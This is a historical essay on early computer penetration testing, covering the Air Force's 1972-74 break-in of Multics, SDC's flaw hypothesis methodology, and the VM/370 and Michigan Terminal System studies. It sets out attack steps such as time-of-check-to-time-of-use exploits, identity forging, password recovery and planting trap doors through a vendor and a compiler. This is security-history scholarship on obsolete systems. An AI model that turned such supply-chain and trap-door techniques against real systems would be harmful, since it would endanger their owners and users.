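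This exception covered many of the systems the Air Force was planning, but not the Data Services Center. Most commands couldn't avoid programming altogether either, because somebody had to maintain the software, often on the same machine. The panel recommended limiting most existing computers to people cleared for everything on them until the research produced something better.

The panel was also worried about networks, which several commands were planning. Computers on a network would tend to accept each other's requests as genuine, so a malicious user who took over a poorly protected machine could use it to request secret data from the others. The panel admitted it did not know how large this problem was and asked for more research.

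The panel did not expect the computer industry to solve these problems without the Air Force. IBM had recently announced that it would spend $40 million on security over five years, five times the cost of the panel's prototype. Anderson noted that the details were unknown and that IBM seemed to be planning to improve an existing product.

### From defence to attack

Schell later dramatized the panel's fears in *Computer Security*, a 1979 article that a military journal reprinted as Schell (2013). It opens with an imaginary KGB officer announcing that Soviet intelligence has penetrated America's computers. The officer compares the achievement to the breaking of German and Japanese ciphers in the Second World War.

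Hunt argues that analysts became experts in computer penetration by testing the United States' own time-sharing systems, and that the US government and its intelligence agencies eventually used the same techniques to attack others.

The evidence for the claim about expertise is good. Hunt relied mainly on Defense Department technical studies from the early 1970s onward, according to *In Cyberwars, U.S. equal parts problem, solution*, an article from William & Mary, where he was a doctoral student. Anderson's appendix supports him, because it explained how to escape from a restricted language, steal passwords and plant altered code in an operating system. Anderson credited Edwards of the NSA with identifying the Trojan horse attack.

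Hunt's evidence that the government used this knowledge offensively is weaker. One of his examples is a CIA plan from the early 1980s to sabotage the trans-Siberian gas pipeline, which supposedly led to an enormous explosion. The story depends heavily on a former American official's account, and others have disputed it. In the usual version, the CIA let Soviet agents steal software with deliberate faults, which is closer to the altered code Anderson warned about than to a tiger team's break-in.

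His other main example is Stuxnet, a program that damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme. The New York Times attributed it to the United States and Israel, with confirmation from anonymous officials. Stuxnet is much better documented than the pipeline story, but it came almost forty years after the GCOS exercises. By then, many people outside the government also knew how to break into computers.

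Hunt also wanted to challenge the popular belief that teenage hackers were the main danger to computers. He told William & Mary that in the early 1980s Defense Department officials were warning reporters about hackers and the Soviet Union while carrying out some of the first offensive operations themselves. He thought journalists had relied too much on these officials and had failed to ask what the department was doing secretly. This would explain why there is so little public evidence of early attacks, but it is not a substitute for that evidence.

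A more direct connection is that two members of Schell's panel, Edwards and Faust, worked for the NSA, which protected American communications and also tried to read those of other countries. Anything they learned about attacking GCOS could have helped colleagues who tried to read foreign communications, though the panel's report does not show that any of them used it.

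## The Air Force attack on Multics, 1972 to 1974

The tiger teams had mostly attacked ordinary commercial systems, which were not designed to withstand a hostile user. In 1972 the Air Force began an attack on Multics, whose designers had made security a main aim from the start.

MIT's Project MAC, Bell Telephone Laboratories and General Electric began designing Multics in 1965, according to the *Multics timeline 1965-2014*. Honeywell later took over General Electric's computer business and sold Multics as a product. The designers planned a "computer utility", a large machine that would serve many customers at once, some with conflicting interests. They also knew from CTSS how much trouble MIT students could cause on a time-sharing system. Van Vleck, in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*, recalls that anyone who could run a program on a mid-1960s computer could take it over. He and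 his colleagues wanted access controls that nobody could bypass.

Honeywell later claimed, in *Multics data security*, that by general consensus no other large general-purpose system protected data so well. The company was praising its own product, but the two officers who broke into Multics for the Air Force also thought it better than its rivals.

### Segments, lists and rings

Multics ran at MIT on the HIS 645, a Honeywell computer. It kept programs and data in segments, separate blocks of memory with their own access rules. For each user's running program, the 645 had a table with an entry for every segment in use. The entry gave the segment's address and showed whether the program could read, write or execute it. The processor was supposed to check the entry every time the program referred to the segment.

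These permissions came from an access control list, which listed who could use a segment and what each person could do with it. Baker could include herself on the list for her Top Secret radar assessment and leave out Adams, who was cleared only for Secret. If Adams's program then tried to open the assessment, the operating system would check the list and refuse.

Multics had eight levels of privilege instead of the usual two. They were called rings and numbered 0 to 7. The core of the operating system ran in ring 0, which had the most privilege, and ordinary users' programs ran in ring 4. A program could enter a more privileged ring only through a gate, an entry point that the system's programmers had provided. The 645's processor had no circuits for rings, so software imitated them by keeping a separate table of segments for each ring and switching tables whenever a program crossed from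 one ring to another.

In *Multics Security Evaluation*, Karger and Schell (1974) wrote that the great strength of this design was its uniformity, since the same check protected every segment, whatever it contained. In older systems, programmers had to anticipate every kind of improper request, which made security "a battle of wits".

Multics also seemed a good base for the reference monitor that Anderson's panel wanted, a mechanism that would check every attempt by a program to access data. The monitor had to be tamper-proof and small enough to prove correct. The rings could protect it from tampering, and the segment tables could route every access through it. Nobody had yet examined whether the core of Multics was simple enough to prove correct.

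### Two officers and some rented computer time

Major Roger Schell, who had commissioned Anderson's panel, carried out the attack with Second Lieutenant Paul Karger. Both had worked on Multics at MIT, Schell as a doctoral student and Karger as an undergraduate. They did the work for the Electronic Systems Division from March 1972 to June 1973, with support from MITRE. The Air Force Data Services Center was considering Multics to serve cleared and uncleared users together. The center needed to know what weaknesses Multics had, whether a reference monitor was practical, what could be improved in the meantime and how much work certification would take.

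The Air Force also wanted to prove to Honeywell that Multics was not secure enough, as Karger and Schell explained in *Thirty Years Later* (2002). Honeywell had declined an Air Force proposal for a project to improve the system's security because it considered Multics secure enough already. The testers therefore wanted to find flaws, but this doesn't weaken the evidence much, because other people could check whether a flaw existed.

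The exercise took less than half of one person's time. Karger and Schell aimed to find one weakness each in the hardware, software and procedures. They would guess where a weakness might lie, confirm it, practise on a 645 at the Rome Air Development Center in New York State, and then use the finished attack on the 645 at MIT. Like a real spy, they tried to read or change sensitive data without alerting the staff.

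MIT routinely sold time on its machine, and the two men bought some. The contract stated that they would use the time for security testing, but the maintenance staff did not know an attack was under way. Any user at MIT could read the Multics source code. The two men used no privileged accounts at MIT, although they had some at Rome. They kept their attack programs encrypted when not in use, and locked the listings and decrypted passwords in a safe approved for Top Secret papers.

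Karger and Schell wrote in their 1974 report that the work required the skill of a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience of programming Multics. They later denied that they had succeeded only through special access, and pointed out that they had left the Multics team months before anyone considered the exercise. They were right that their accounts gave them no special access, but Schell had written his doctoral thesis on part of the system. Someone new to Multics, with the same account and source code, would probably have needed longer.

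### A test every minute

All the protection in Multics depended on the circuits that checked the segment tables. To find out whether the circuits ever failed, Karger and Schell wrote a program called the subverter, which ran in the background of a session at MIT. Once a minute, it tried an operation that the hardware was supposed to refuse or handle safely. Fourteen of its 22 tests tried privileged instructions, and others tried to write without permission, go beyond the end of a segment, or use instruction codes marked as illegal.

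The subverter ran for 1,100 hours over a year and made about 69,000 attempts. It detected no component failures, but it found an instruction missing from the machine's documentation. The Ware task force had worried about such instructions, though this one seemed only to store the contents of an internal register.

While experimenting with the subverter, they also found a way around the access check. The 645 had an "execute" instruction that told the processor to carry out another instruction stored elsewhere. In one precise arrangement of three segments, the processor carried it out without checking the user's rights to the data, so a user could read or change a segment that was closed to him. If he arranged the instructions slightly differently, the check worked.

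Honeywell told the two officers informally that its engineers had introduced the mistake while modifying the MIT machine and then repeated it on every other 645. MIT's developers agreed that a modification was probably responsible. *Some Multics Security Holes Which Were Closed by 6180 Hardware* (Saltzer, Janson and Hunt, 1974) concluded, as the Ware report had, that even a sound design needs to be recertified after every change.

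The subverter closely resembled the automatic attacking program that the Ware task force had proposed. It was valuable largely because Karger and Schell had included complicated and rarely used instruction sequences, where experience suggested that engineers made mistakes. Tests of obvious violations alone might have missed the flaw, even after 69,000 attempts.

### An address that changed after the check

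The best example of a software flaw involved the arguments that a user's program passed to ring 0. An argument is information supplied with a request, often including an address. Suppose Adams requests information from a routine in ring 0 and gives the address where it should write the answer. The routine can write in places that Adams cannot, so if it used his address without checking that he was allowed to write there, he could make it overwrite part of the operating system.

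On the 645, a program called the argument validator was supposed to prevent this. It first copied Adams's list of arguments into ring 0, so that another program could not alter the list after the check. It then followed each address to a segment and checked in Adams's ring 4 table whether he had the right to use that segment. If he did, the ring 0 routine went ahead.

The designers had assumed that an address would lead to the same place each time. But an address on the 645 could lead to a word in memory that held another address, and one type of these words changed whenever the processor used it. After each use, it pointed to the next location. With such a word, Adams could attack as follows:

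1. He prepares a chain of addresses that leads first to his own segment and then, on the next use, to a location that only ring 0 can change.
2. The validator follows the chain to his own segment and approves the request.
3. The act of following the chain moves it on to the protected location.
4. The ring 0 routine follows the chain again and writes its answer there.

Copying the argument list did not help, because the word that changed was further along the chain. If a routine used the address more than once, Adams could add more steps.

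This flaw let an attacker change protected data one word at a time. For easier access, Karger and Schell used it to copy a protected segment's entry from the ring 0 table into the attacker's own table, with full rights to read, write and execute. An ordinary program could then use the segment freely. Afterwards they restored the old entry so that a printout of memory from a later crash would not show what they had done.

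MIT's programmers fixed the flaw independently in February 1973, so the two officers confirmed it on the Rome machine, which had an older version of Multics. Saltzer (1973) wrote in *Repaired Security Bugs in Multics* that the repair banned arguments containing this kind of indirect address. He said the old validator had not followed the chain at all, whereas Karger and Schell said it had followed the chain once. All three agreed that a user could make the operating system write into its own data.

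### A faster way to report errors

Two other software flaws began as improvements. In master mode, the 645 ignored access permissions, so the original design allowed this mode only in ring 0. But when a user's program made an error, such as dividing by zero, the system had to enter ring 0 and return before it could report the error. This was slow, so the developers moved the reporting routine, called the signaller, into the user's ring and left it in master mode.

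They thought this was safe because a user could enter the signaller only at its first instruction, where a short piece of code checked the request. Its programmers had meant this check to catch accidental errors inside ring 0. If the request was invalid, the code jumped to a routine that crashed the system, but it looked up that routine's address through a register the user could change. An attacker could therefore send an invalid request and make the processor jump wherever he chose, still in master mode.

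Before the jump, the code also saved the contents of the processor's registers at a location given by another register. That register had originally been locked so that users could not change it, but the developers had unlocked it to make some programming languages easier to support. They began searching ring 0 for code that relied on the lock but never finished. Karger and Schell guessed that the search had missed some, and this code was an example. By choosing the contents of the registers and where the system saved them, Karger and Schell could put a small trap door in an unused part of the operating system. The trap door lasted until the next restart, which came at least once a day.

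Some of their attacks drew attention because they crashed the system. In June 1972 the attackers crashed a machine, presumably MIT's, because they worked from an out-of-date program listing. The maintenance staff blamed a disk error. In October they had to retype an attack at MIT by hand because the two sites lacked a good communications link, and typos crashed the system twice. The Rome machine never crashed. Karger and Schell wrote in 2002 that one of their rules had been to do no real harm, but these crashes must at least have interrupted other people's work.

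### A forged name and a password on a slip of paper

Karger and Schell could now read and change the operating system's own data, including a protected record of who was running each program. Multics compared the name in that record with its access control lists. The two men changed the name in their own record to another user's, a technique they called the "ultimate weapon", and the system gave them all of that user's rights. The record held a second copy of the name for messages to the operator. They left that copy alone, so the messages still showed the name they had used to log in, as did the list of current users.

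The attackers took the password file for completeness but thought it had little value to someone already inside. An intruder who could read the most heavily protected file on the machine could probably read everything else, and logging in with a stolen password might attract attention.

Multics stored passwords only in scrambled form, but the Air Force team could still recover them from the stolen file. Van Vleck, who was not a cryptographer, had written the scrambling program, which squared each password as a number and discarded some of the digits. Reversing this should have left only 32 possibilities to try for each password. A mistake in the compiler made the squares come out wrong, so the team had to build special tables, but it still needed to try only a few hundred possibilities per password. At a meeting in a Honeywell conference room, the team handed Van Vleck his own password on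 a slip of paper. The developers soon adopted a stronger method.

The staff also checked when each of the system's programs was last changed. Attackers could defeat this check by changing a program and then resetting its date. Multics had a routine for resetting dates, intended for restoring files from backup tapes, and ordinary users could call it.

### Trap doors in Honeywell's software

Karger and Schell tried to plant a lasting trap door at MIT, because an attacker who relies on a programmer's mistake loses access when someone fixes it. Honeywell's programmers developed Multics at MIT and prepared new versions there for other customers. In *The Legacy of Multics in Computer Security*, Van Vleck lists trusted hardware, installation and operation among the assumptions behind the system's security. A trap door planted at MIT would undermine this assumption for every customer.

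The team first put a trap door in a routine for deleting directories, but learned that the developers were about to rewrite and recompile it, so they planted another in a routine that checked the names of devices. To do this, they forged the identity of someone who maintained the system's program library, altered two stored copies of the compiled routine and reset the dates. The change took effect when the staff next made a system tape. After that, any program that called the routine with the right 72-bit password could copy a word to or from any location in ring 0. Nobody was likely to trigger the trap door by accident, because the password had more than four thousand billion billion possible values.

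The work took about 18 hours. When the Air Force told Honeywell about its findings in the spring of 1973, the company recompiled the routine before the trap door could reach other customers.

A second trap door did reach them. The 1974 report only hinted at this, stating that the testers had made a change to software for the new HIS 6180 computer that "could have included a trap door", and that the change had gone from MIT to every 6180 in the field. Karger and Schell revealed in their retrospective that the trap door was real but disarmed, and that changing one instruction would have made it work. They also confirmed that Honeywell had delivered it to the Air Force's machine in the Pentagon. Despite the hint, nobody found it until about a year after the report appeared, when it returned an odd error message during a security audit at General Motors.

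Van Vleck writes instead that nobody ever discovered a back door in any 6180 Multics. He may have meant only a working one. If he also meant ones that didn't work, Karger and Schell's account is more convincing, because they placed the trap door themselves, named the routine and had already hinted at it in 1974.

The test showed that an attacker could quietly spread altered software through a manufacturer. He would not need direct access to the Pentagon's computer, because Honeywell would deliver the trap door for him. Karger and Schell pointed out that Honeywell was also developing software for WWMCCS, the military command network, on a fairly open time-sharing system in Phoenix, using uncleared staff.

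### The compiler trap door

The trap doors at MIT were in the object code, the machine instructions that a compiler produces, so someone reading the source code would not see them. But they would disappear when the staff recompiled the affected routine. An attacker could alter the source code instead, though somebody might notice the change.

Karger and Schell described a way to avoid both problems by corrupting the compiler. Most of ring 0, the core of the operating system, was written in the language PL/I. A corrupted PL/I compiler could detect when it was translating part of ring 0 and add a trap door to the object code without showing it in the printed listing.

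The owner might then recompile the compiler to remove the corruption. But the PL/I compiler was itself written in PL/I, so he would have to compile it with the corrupted version, which could recognise the compiler's source code and add the corruption to the new copy. The owner could read every line of source code, find nothing wrong, recompile the whole system and still have a trap door in it.

They did not build one. They estimated that it would cost perhaps five times as much as the attacks they carried out, and thought even several hundred times as much would be a trivial sum for a foreign intelligence service.

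Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, did build one in an early version of Unix. He made the idea famous in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, in which he concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document" and asked for help identifying it. Karger and Schell sent him a new copy of their report, and he corrected the reference when a magazine reprinted the lecture in 1989.

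The Air Force had required Honeywell to supply the source code with the Pentagon's Multics so that it could recompile the system itself. Recompiling was a good defence against the trap doors at MIT, but Van Vleck points out that it would not have worked against a corrupted compiler unless the Air Force had written its own PL/I compiler from scratch.

### What the attacks cost

Karger and Schell estimated the working time and computer charges for each attack, from finding the flaw to developing a convenient way to use it:

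| Attack | Hours | Computer charges |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing the access check with "execute" | 73 | $280 |
| Changing an address after the check | 30 | $330 |
| Jumping from the signaller in master mode | 2.5 | $20 |
| Misusing the unlocked register | 88.5 | $550 |
| Forging a user's identity | 15 | $120 |
| Planting the trap door in the device routine | 18 | $80 |
| Copying the password file | 30 | $180 |
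| Total | 257 | $1,560 |

The total is about six and a half working weeks. They kept no exact records but believed the true figures were probably somewhat lower. The table leaves out the work of writing the subverter and unscrambling the passwords. They confirmed the signaller attack but did not develop it further.

Anderson's panel had estimated that attacking an existing system would take up to a month's work and about $1,000 of computer time. The argument attack on Multics took 30 hours and cost $330. By this measure, the best-designed commercial system took no more time or money to penetrate than the others, though the comparison is rough because Karger and Schell knew Multics unusually well.

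### Flaws in the new machine

By the time the report appeared, Honeywell was replacing the 645 with the 6180, which implemented rings in hardware. Each pointer carried the number of the ring it came from. When a ring 0 routine used an address supplied by Adams, the processor checked his rights at the time of use, so he could no longer pass the check with one address and have the routine use another.

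The new hardware made the 645 attacks described in the report obsolete, but Karger and Schell soon found others. The first time an Air Force analyst logged in to a 6180, one of the subverter's tests crashed it. Another flaw came from the improved design, which combined the separate segment tables that the 645 had kept for each ring. The most powerful gate into ring 0 appeared twice in the combined table. One entry correctly kept ordinary users out, but the other, which had been usable only from ring 0 on the 645, let them in. The two officers found, confirmed and used this flaw in less than five hours.

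On 14 September 1973 they demonstrated the flaw by printing an unauthorised message on the operator's console at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix. Karger and Schell later explained that the message quoted a press release in which Honeywell had wrongly announced that the Air Force had found some security problems, that all were fixed and that the Air Force now "certified" Multics. Honeywell did not identify the cause of the flaw until March 1974.

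### Unfit for secrets, but better than its rivals

The 1974 report concluded that Multics was not secure and that the Data Services Center could not use it for an open multilevel system. A malicious user could break in at any time with little effort. Karger and Schell had not searched thoroughly and were sure that other flaws remained. They had not examined some major parts of the system, such as input and output. Restricting users to ready-made queries would not help much, because a trap door could respond to a special sequence of typed characters.

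They nevertheless judged Multics significantly better than other commercial systems. In OS/360 and GCOS, the security code was scattered throughout the operating system, so a full review would be practically endless. The Multics code was organised well enough for reviewers to find the parts that mattered for security.

This judgement came from studying the design. The attacks had succeeded against both Multics and its rivals, so the results alone could not show which system was better. Karger and Schell could compare the systems because they understood why each attack had worked. They traced most of the flaws to places where someone had broken the design's own rules, for example by moving master mode out of ring 0.

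As a compromise, they recommended making some improvements to Multics and letting people with Secret and Top Secret clearances share it, provided that the authorities judged all of them reasonably trustworthy. Adams and Baker could use the same machine, but the uncleared programmers would have to stay off it. The most important improvement was to label every segment with its classification. Users controlled the access lists, so Baker might mistakenly give Adams permission to read her assessment. With labels, the system could refuse him anyway.

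This arrangement still relied heavily on Adams's honesty, since he could exploit the same flaws as a malicious user. Karger and Schell thought an open system would require restructuring Multics around a security kernel, a core small and simple enough to certify as correct.

### The developers' list of holes

Saltzer had also been collecting flaws. In February 1973 he began circulating descriptions of repaired ones and asked his colleagues how each had got into the system and why nobody had noticed it sooner. A systematic check of the operating system's entry points had uncovered about 30 other problems with arguments.

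The later memo by Saltzer and colleagues shows how these mistakes had accumulated. Multics had about 150 gates that users could call, and a programmer had to declare how the system should check each gate's arguments. In some cases the programmer had declared that the system would only read from an address when it actually wrote to it. Six gates or entry points had no checks at all. Access lists restricted them to supposedly responsible people, and the developers suspected that this had been the excuse for not writing the checks. The 6180 eliminated this source of mistakes by checking arguments automatically.

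*Multics Security Holes List, Revision 6* (Saltzer and Hunt, 1974) described 22 known problems that had not been fully fixed on the MIT system in February 1974. Nine could only deny service to other users, for example by crashing the machine, while the other 13 could expose or alter information. Someone who dialled in at the right moment might be connected to another person's program. A performance-measuring tool let certain users read what others were typing, including passwords.

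One entry on the list also weakened the claim that the 6180 had solved the argument problem. The new hardware relied on information about which ring an address had come from, but some code from an older compiler could lose this information when it copied the address. More than 20 per cent of the procedures in ring 0 still came from that compiler, and nobody had checked them all for this fault.

In both documents, the developers insisted that the flaws were "implementation goofs" or local mistakes, and that none required a change to the basic design. Karger and Schell largely agreed about the individual flaws but concluded that a sound design protects secrets only if the programmers have carried it out correctly, and in 1974 nobody could show that they had. Even if the developers repaired every known flaw, the Air Force still had to worry about undiscovered ones.

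Saltzer also differed somewhat with Karger and Schell about secrecy. He included Schell among the recipients of the list but asked everyone to protect their copies, so that the staff could make repairs on schedule instead of in a rush. Karger and Schell argued that hiding flaws did not stop a skilled attacker and could delay a proper solution. Still, they held back their own report until the developers had repaired the flaws it described.

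### Looking back in 2002

The exercise achieved its immediate purpose. Honeywell added classification labels and other controls to Multics and supplied them to every customer. In 1985 the improved system earned a B2 rating under the government's new security standard. Karger and Schell thought it important that these features were part of the ordinary product, because application developers then had to make their programs work with them.

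In 2002 they complained mainly that computer security had become worse since 1974. One of their examples was the buffer overflow, a common type of attack in which a program accepts more data than it has room for and the excess overwrites something important. Multics had suffered almost none. Its main language, PL/I, required programmers to set a maximum length for text, and its hardware could prevent data from being executed as a program. Most later systems used C, in which programmers had to check the length themselves.

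They also compared sizes. Ring 0 of Multics took up about 628 kilobytes in 1973, which people then considered very large. The security module of SELinux, a version of Linux that the NSA had strengthened, took up an estimated 1,767 kilobytes with its example rules, not counting the rest of Linux. They admitted that the figures were inexact, and size is only a rough guide to the number of mistakes, but the comparison suggests that reviewers in 2002 had a harder job.

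Karger and Schell still thought penetration tests could find flaws for an owner to repair, and Karger worked in an IBM laboratory that carried them out. But they considered the tests useless against a trap door that responds only to a secret password, because the testers would not know the password. Their own trap door in the 6180 supports this view, although auditors at General Motors eventually found it through its odd error message.

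Karger and Schell argued that the better solution, a small, verified kernel, had since proved practical. Their main examples were a system for VAX computers, which Karger had worked on, and a commercial kernel called GEMSOS, which Schell had worked on, so they were not impartial. They also acknowledged that manufacturers saw little demand for such products. Honeywell, MIT, MITRE and the Air Force began designing a kernel for Multics, but in August 1976 the Air Force ordered its computer security work to stop. Multics never got the kernel, so no tiger team could test it.

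## Turning break-ins into a method: SDC, IBM's VM/370 and the Michigan system

The result of a penetration test depended heavily on the team, as Anderson had complained, so owners could not easily use such tests to compare computers. Accounts of early tests made comparison even harder because they described the attacks that had worked and included little about the ideas that had failed.

The System Development Corporation (SDC) tried to make the work less dependent on talent with a procedure it called the flaw hypothesis methodology. Weissman devised the method and wrote it up at SDC in 1973, and his colleague Richard Linde published a paper on it two years later. Weissman (1995) described it in detail for the US Navy in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*. He was describing his own invention more than twenty years later, so his account may be neater than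 the procedure his teams actually followed. But the main stages match those in a much shorter summary from 1980, by students who had learned the method from SDC's papers.

### A form for every suspicion

Before a test, the team and its sponsor agreed which system to attack, whether the testers would play outsiders or authorised users, and when the work would end. They could stop after finding a set number of flaws or after reading a dummy secret file. In practice, most tests ended when the money ran out. Weissman recommended using about four people for no more than six months, because the work was exhausting and tired teams found fewer flaws.

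The team studied the system's manuals, design papers and program listings, then met to suggest ways of attacking it. Each suggestion was a flaw hypothesis, a specific guess that somebody could later confirm or reject.

To help the team think of hypotheses, Weissman listed ten productive places to look. Flaws in similar systems were among the best starting points. Another was the boundary between two unlike parts, such as the hardware and the software, because managers seldom made anyone responsible for designing it. Testers also looked for oddities. On some Burroughs computers, for example, only the compiler was supposed to set the markers that gave a program its access rights, but a user could get round this by importing code from elsewhere. The list also included simple coding mistakes, though Weissman thought them a poor target because they occurred in no logical pattern.

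The testers wrote each hypothesis on a one-page form. One of Weissman's sample forms concerns a computer delivered with a ready-made account for the security officer. The suspected flaw is that the manufacturer's original password still works. Weissman suggested attacking the account by trying "SO" or the manufacturer's name as the password. He recorded under results that the password was ADMIN.

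The team then graded each hypothesis high, medium or low for how likely the flaw was to exist, and again for how much damage it could do, which gave nine possible ranks. They added a third grade for the estimated work needed to demonstrate the flaw. The security officer's password ranked high for both likelihood and damage and took little work, so it was an obvious early test. Breaking a cipher might do as much damage, but would take so much work that the team would usually leave it until later. Testers normally examined only the hypotheses with high and medium ranks.

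They did most of this on paper, comparing the hypothesis with the program listings and design documents. A tester spent at most a few days on each form. The team saved live tests for complicated or timing-dependent flaws, and preferably ran them on a separate copy of the system, since a successful attack might crash the system or destroy files.

At daily meetings, the team asked whether each confirmed flaw was an example of a more general problem. In one IBM system, SDC's testers traced a simple coding error to a macro, a piece of standard code that programmers insert wherever they need it, so the same error was in several parts of the system. A confirmed flaw could lead the team to new hypotheses, and the cycle began again. By the 1990s Weissman had added a final stage, in which the team recommended repairs or other precautions.

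On a weakly protected system, he expected four people to write about 1,000 forms in six months, assess the 400 most promising and confirm between 50 and 100 flaws. Each person would confirm one flaw every one or two weeks on average, and some 600 suspected flaws would go unexamined. These are round figures for a typical project, and they don't fit well with his estimate that one person could check 10 to 20 forms a month. Even at the faster rate, 400 forms would take 20 person-months, but his model schedule allowed only eight for checking them.

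### Flaws or a prize?

Weissman wanted testers to look for flaws rather than compete to reach a hidden file. In the early 1980s, a highly sensitive agency gave a team a week to find a dummy file on a system the agency considered well protected. Within an hour, the team had found the flaws it expected, planted a trap door and begun searching for the file.

But the planted code was a few bytes out of place and made the test terminal print endlessly. The agency's observer watched in awe as the testers used another terminal to repair the code they had planted in the running operating system. The agency stopped the exercise, convinced that it needed a serious examination of its flaws.

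Weissman told this story to warn that a team chasing a prize wastes effort on making one break-in work when it could be finding more flaws. His argument is good if the owner already accepts that the system is vulnerable. This agency didn't, and the break-in persuaded it within an hour. A list of suspected flaws might not have done so. Weissman acknowledged elsewhere that testers had used such demonstrations as "shock therapy" for sceptical managers.

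### IBM's VM/370

One of SDC's early subjects was VM/370, an operating system for IBM's System/370 computers. Its control program managed the hardware and created virtual machines (Seawright and MacKinnon, 1979), each of which behaved like a separate computer and could run its own operating system. If Adams, with his Secret clearance, took over the operating system on his virtual machine, he would still have to defeat the control program to read the Top Secret assessment on Baker's.

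Ray Phillips wrote SDC's final report on the system in October 1973. Attanasio, Markstein and Phillips described the study in *Penetrating an Operating System* (1976), published in IBM's technical journal. They found that most of the weaknesses involved input and output, and that the design's relative simplicity gave the best protection.

The trouble with input and output came from how System/370 moved data. A program gave a list of commands, called a channel program, to separate hardware that carried data between memory and devices such as disks. This hardware could write to parts of memory that the user's ordinary instructions could not reach. A channel program could also change its own commands while running.

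The control program checked each channel program before letting it run. But Weissman writes that the testers got past this check with "puns", commands that could be read in more than one way. The control program checked the commands as they stood at that moment, and the hardware could interpret them differently later.

Weissman cites the VM/370 study for another attack, which he credits to Linde and Phillips. It joined three minor flaws, a technique that SDC called beading. The attack used a breakpoint, which a programmer sets to stop a program at a chosen instruction. The operating system moved that instruction into its own protected memory and put a jump in its place. When the user removed the breakpoint, the system put the instruction back. Linde and Phillips proceeded as follows:

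1. They set a breakpoint at a specially prepared instruction, so that the operating system was holding a piece of their code.
2. They started copying a long string of characters that crossed from one page of memory to the next.
3. They regained control before the copying had finished, and released the second page. The copying failed, and a hardware flaw left behind the address of the system's own map of memory instead of the address of the string.
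4. They removed the breakpoint. The system tried to put their instruction back, but used the wrong address and wrote it over part of the memory map.

This gave them control of the machine. Each of the three flaws seemed harmless on its own, so a team that ranked its forms one at a time might have put all three near the bottom. SDC's daily meetings partly solved this problem, because someone who had found a seemingly useless flaw could hear about one a colleague had found.

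The finding about simplicity suited IBM, which was selling VM/370, but there were good technical reasons for it. The control program did little except divide the hardware among virtual machines. Darrel Van Buer of SDC made this argument in a 1984 online message, *VM/370 Security*, writing that the huge operating system MVS was unavoidably full of bugs but was isolated from other users' virtual machines when it ran in one of its own. The two findings also fit together, since the control program was weakest at its least simple job, working out what a user's channel program would do.

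Donovan and Madnick (1975), in *Hierarchical Approach to Computer System Integrity*, compared VM/370's three levels with the two levels of a conventional system. The extra level helps if an attacker must break through both the operating system and the control program. It helps much less if he already runs the operating system on his own virtual machine, because then he only has to break through the control program.

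### A class attacks its own university

SDC's testers were specialists, so their success did not show whether anyone else could use the method. A graduate class at the University of Michigan provided a better test by attacking the university's own computer. Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues published the results in 1980 in *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*.

The Michigan Terminal System (MTS) ran on a single large machine with about 25,000 user accounts, and on a typical afternoon more than 250 people were using it from terminals. The university's Computing Center invited the class to attack it. The students mainly tried to read or change files they had no right to access, using ordinary accounts with no special privileges. They also looked for ways to crash the system, but they did not try to trick the staff or enter the building.

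The testers had the complete program listings, and the Computing Center's staff lectured them during the first few weeks on how the system worked. This was fair because the designers meant MTS to be safe even from users who had read all its code.

The class had twelve members, with one student as project manager and the rest in three groups. Each group took different parts of the system, and the whole team met weekly. The students had several years' experience with MTS and had all taken a course on operating system design, but none had formal training in penetration. They followed SDC's published method and kept written reports of suspected flaws, including those they could not confirm.

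The most important target was an area of memory called the system segment. Every user's job had one, which held the user's identity, privileges and accounting data. The system's own routines needed to change it as they ran. Until shortly before the study, the designers had protected it only by keeping its layout secret. Programmers at Wayne State University, which also used MTS, had since written software that made it inaccessible whenever a user's own code was running.

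### A line number becomes an address

Early in the project, the students found a way past this protection. When a user's program called a system routine, it passed the location of a list of addresses where the routine would put its results. Before it started, the routine checked that every address on the list was in the user's own memory. But the list itself was also in the user's own memory, so one of its entries could contain the address of another entry.

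The students needed a routine that returned at least two results and let them choose what those results would be. One routine, which read a line from a file, returned the line's number and its length as well as the text. Suppose an attacker wants to put the number 12 into location 50,000, inside the system segment. He creates a file containing a line that is numbered 50,000 and is 12 characters long. The attack then works like this:

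1. In the list entry for the line's length, he puts a harmless address in his own memory. In the entry for the line's number, he puts the location of the length entry.
2. The routine checks both addresses, finds that they are in his memory and goes ahead.
3. It stores the line number, 50,000, where he has told it to. This replaces the harmless address in the length entry.
4. It stores the length, 12, at the address now in that entry, which is location 50,000.

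The routine had approved one address and used another. SDC called this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw, and Multics had also contained one. Weissman describes a version in which a second program changes the value in the short interval between the check and the use, so the attacker has to get the timing right. The Michigan attacker didn't need to time anything, because the system routine made the change itself. The routine could have prevented this attack by first copying the list into protected memory and then using only the copy.

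The flaw also shows how the method worked in practice. The students suspected that the addresses could change, and a short test program confirmed it. They then had to search for a routine that would let them choose what to write. After finding one, they generalised and discovered that several other routines had essentially the same flaw.

### What the students could reach

The students realised how powerful the flaw was only after they had worked out which protections depended on which others, as SDC's papers advised. By changing his system segment, a user could take on another person's identity and open that person's files without attacking the file system. By changing one particular bit, he could switch off the software protection completely. His program could then ask the operating system to switch off the hardware protection too, and he could rewrite the operating system itself.

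The students called this a total penetration, the "checkmate" of an attack. Once they knew that write access to the system segment would lead to it, they could concentrate on finding other ways to get that access, without carrying out the whole sequence each time.

The students also used the map of dependencies to decide what to leave alone. Attackers had often succeeded through input and output, as they had on VM/370. But MTS did not let users write channel programs, so a user would have to defeat the main protection before exploiting a mistake in that code. The students gave it little attention, which saved them many hours. The risk of this shortcut is that a mistake in the map leaves part of the system unexamined.

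Hebbard and colleagues reported several total penetrations. Some made a trusted routine change the system segment, as in the line-number example. Others made a trusted routine jump to the user's own code while the routine's privileges were still in force. This worked because the system stored the jump's destination in memory that the user could change.

Apart from the total penetrations, the students had limited success. The file system withstood every direct attack, but they found ways to get free computer time, usually by making a job end so abnormally that the system failed to record the charge. They also found passwords in an area of memory that every user could read, and a rare sequence of instructions that made the system stop responding to anyone.

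The operators had invited the attack and answered the students' questions, and all the known flaws had been removed by the time the paper appeared. The project also created a risk when word of one flaw leaked, and the students were more careful for the rest of the term.

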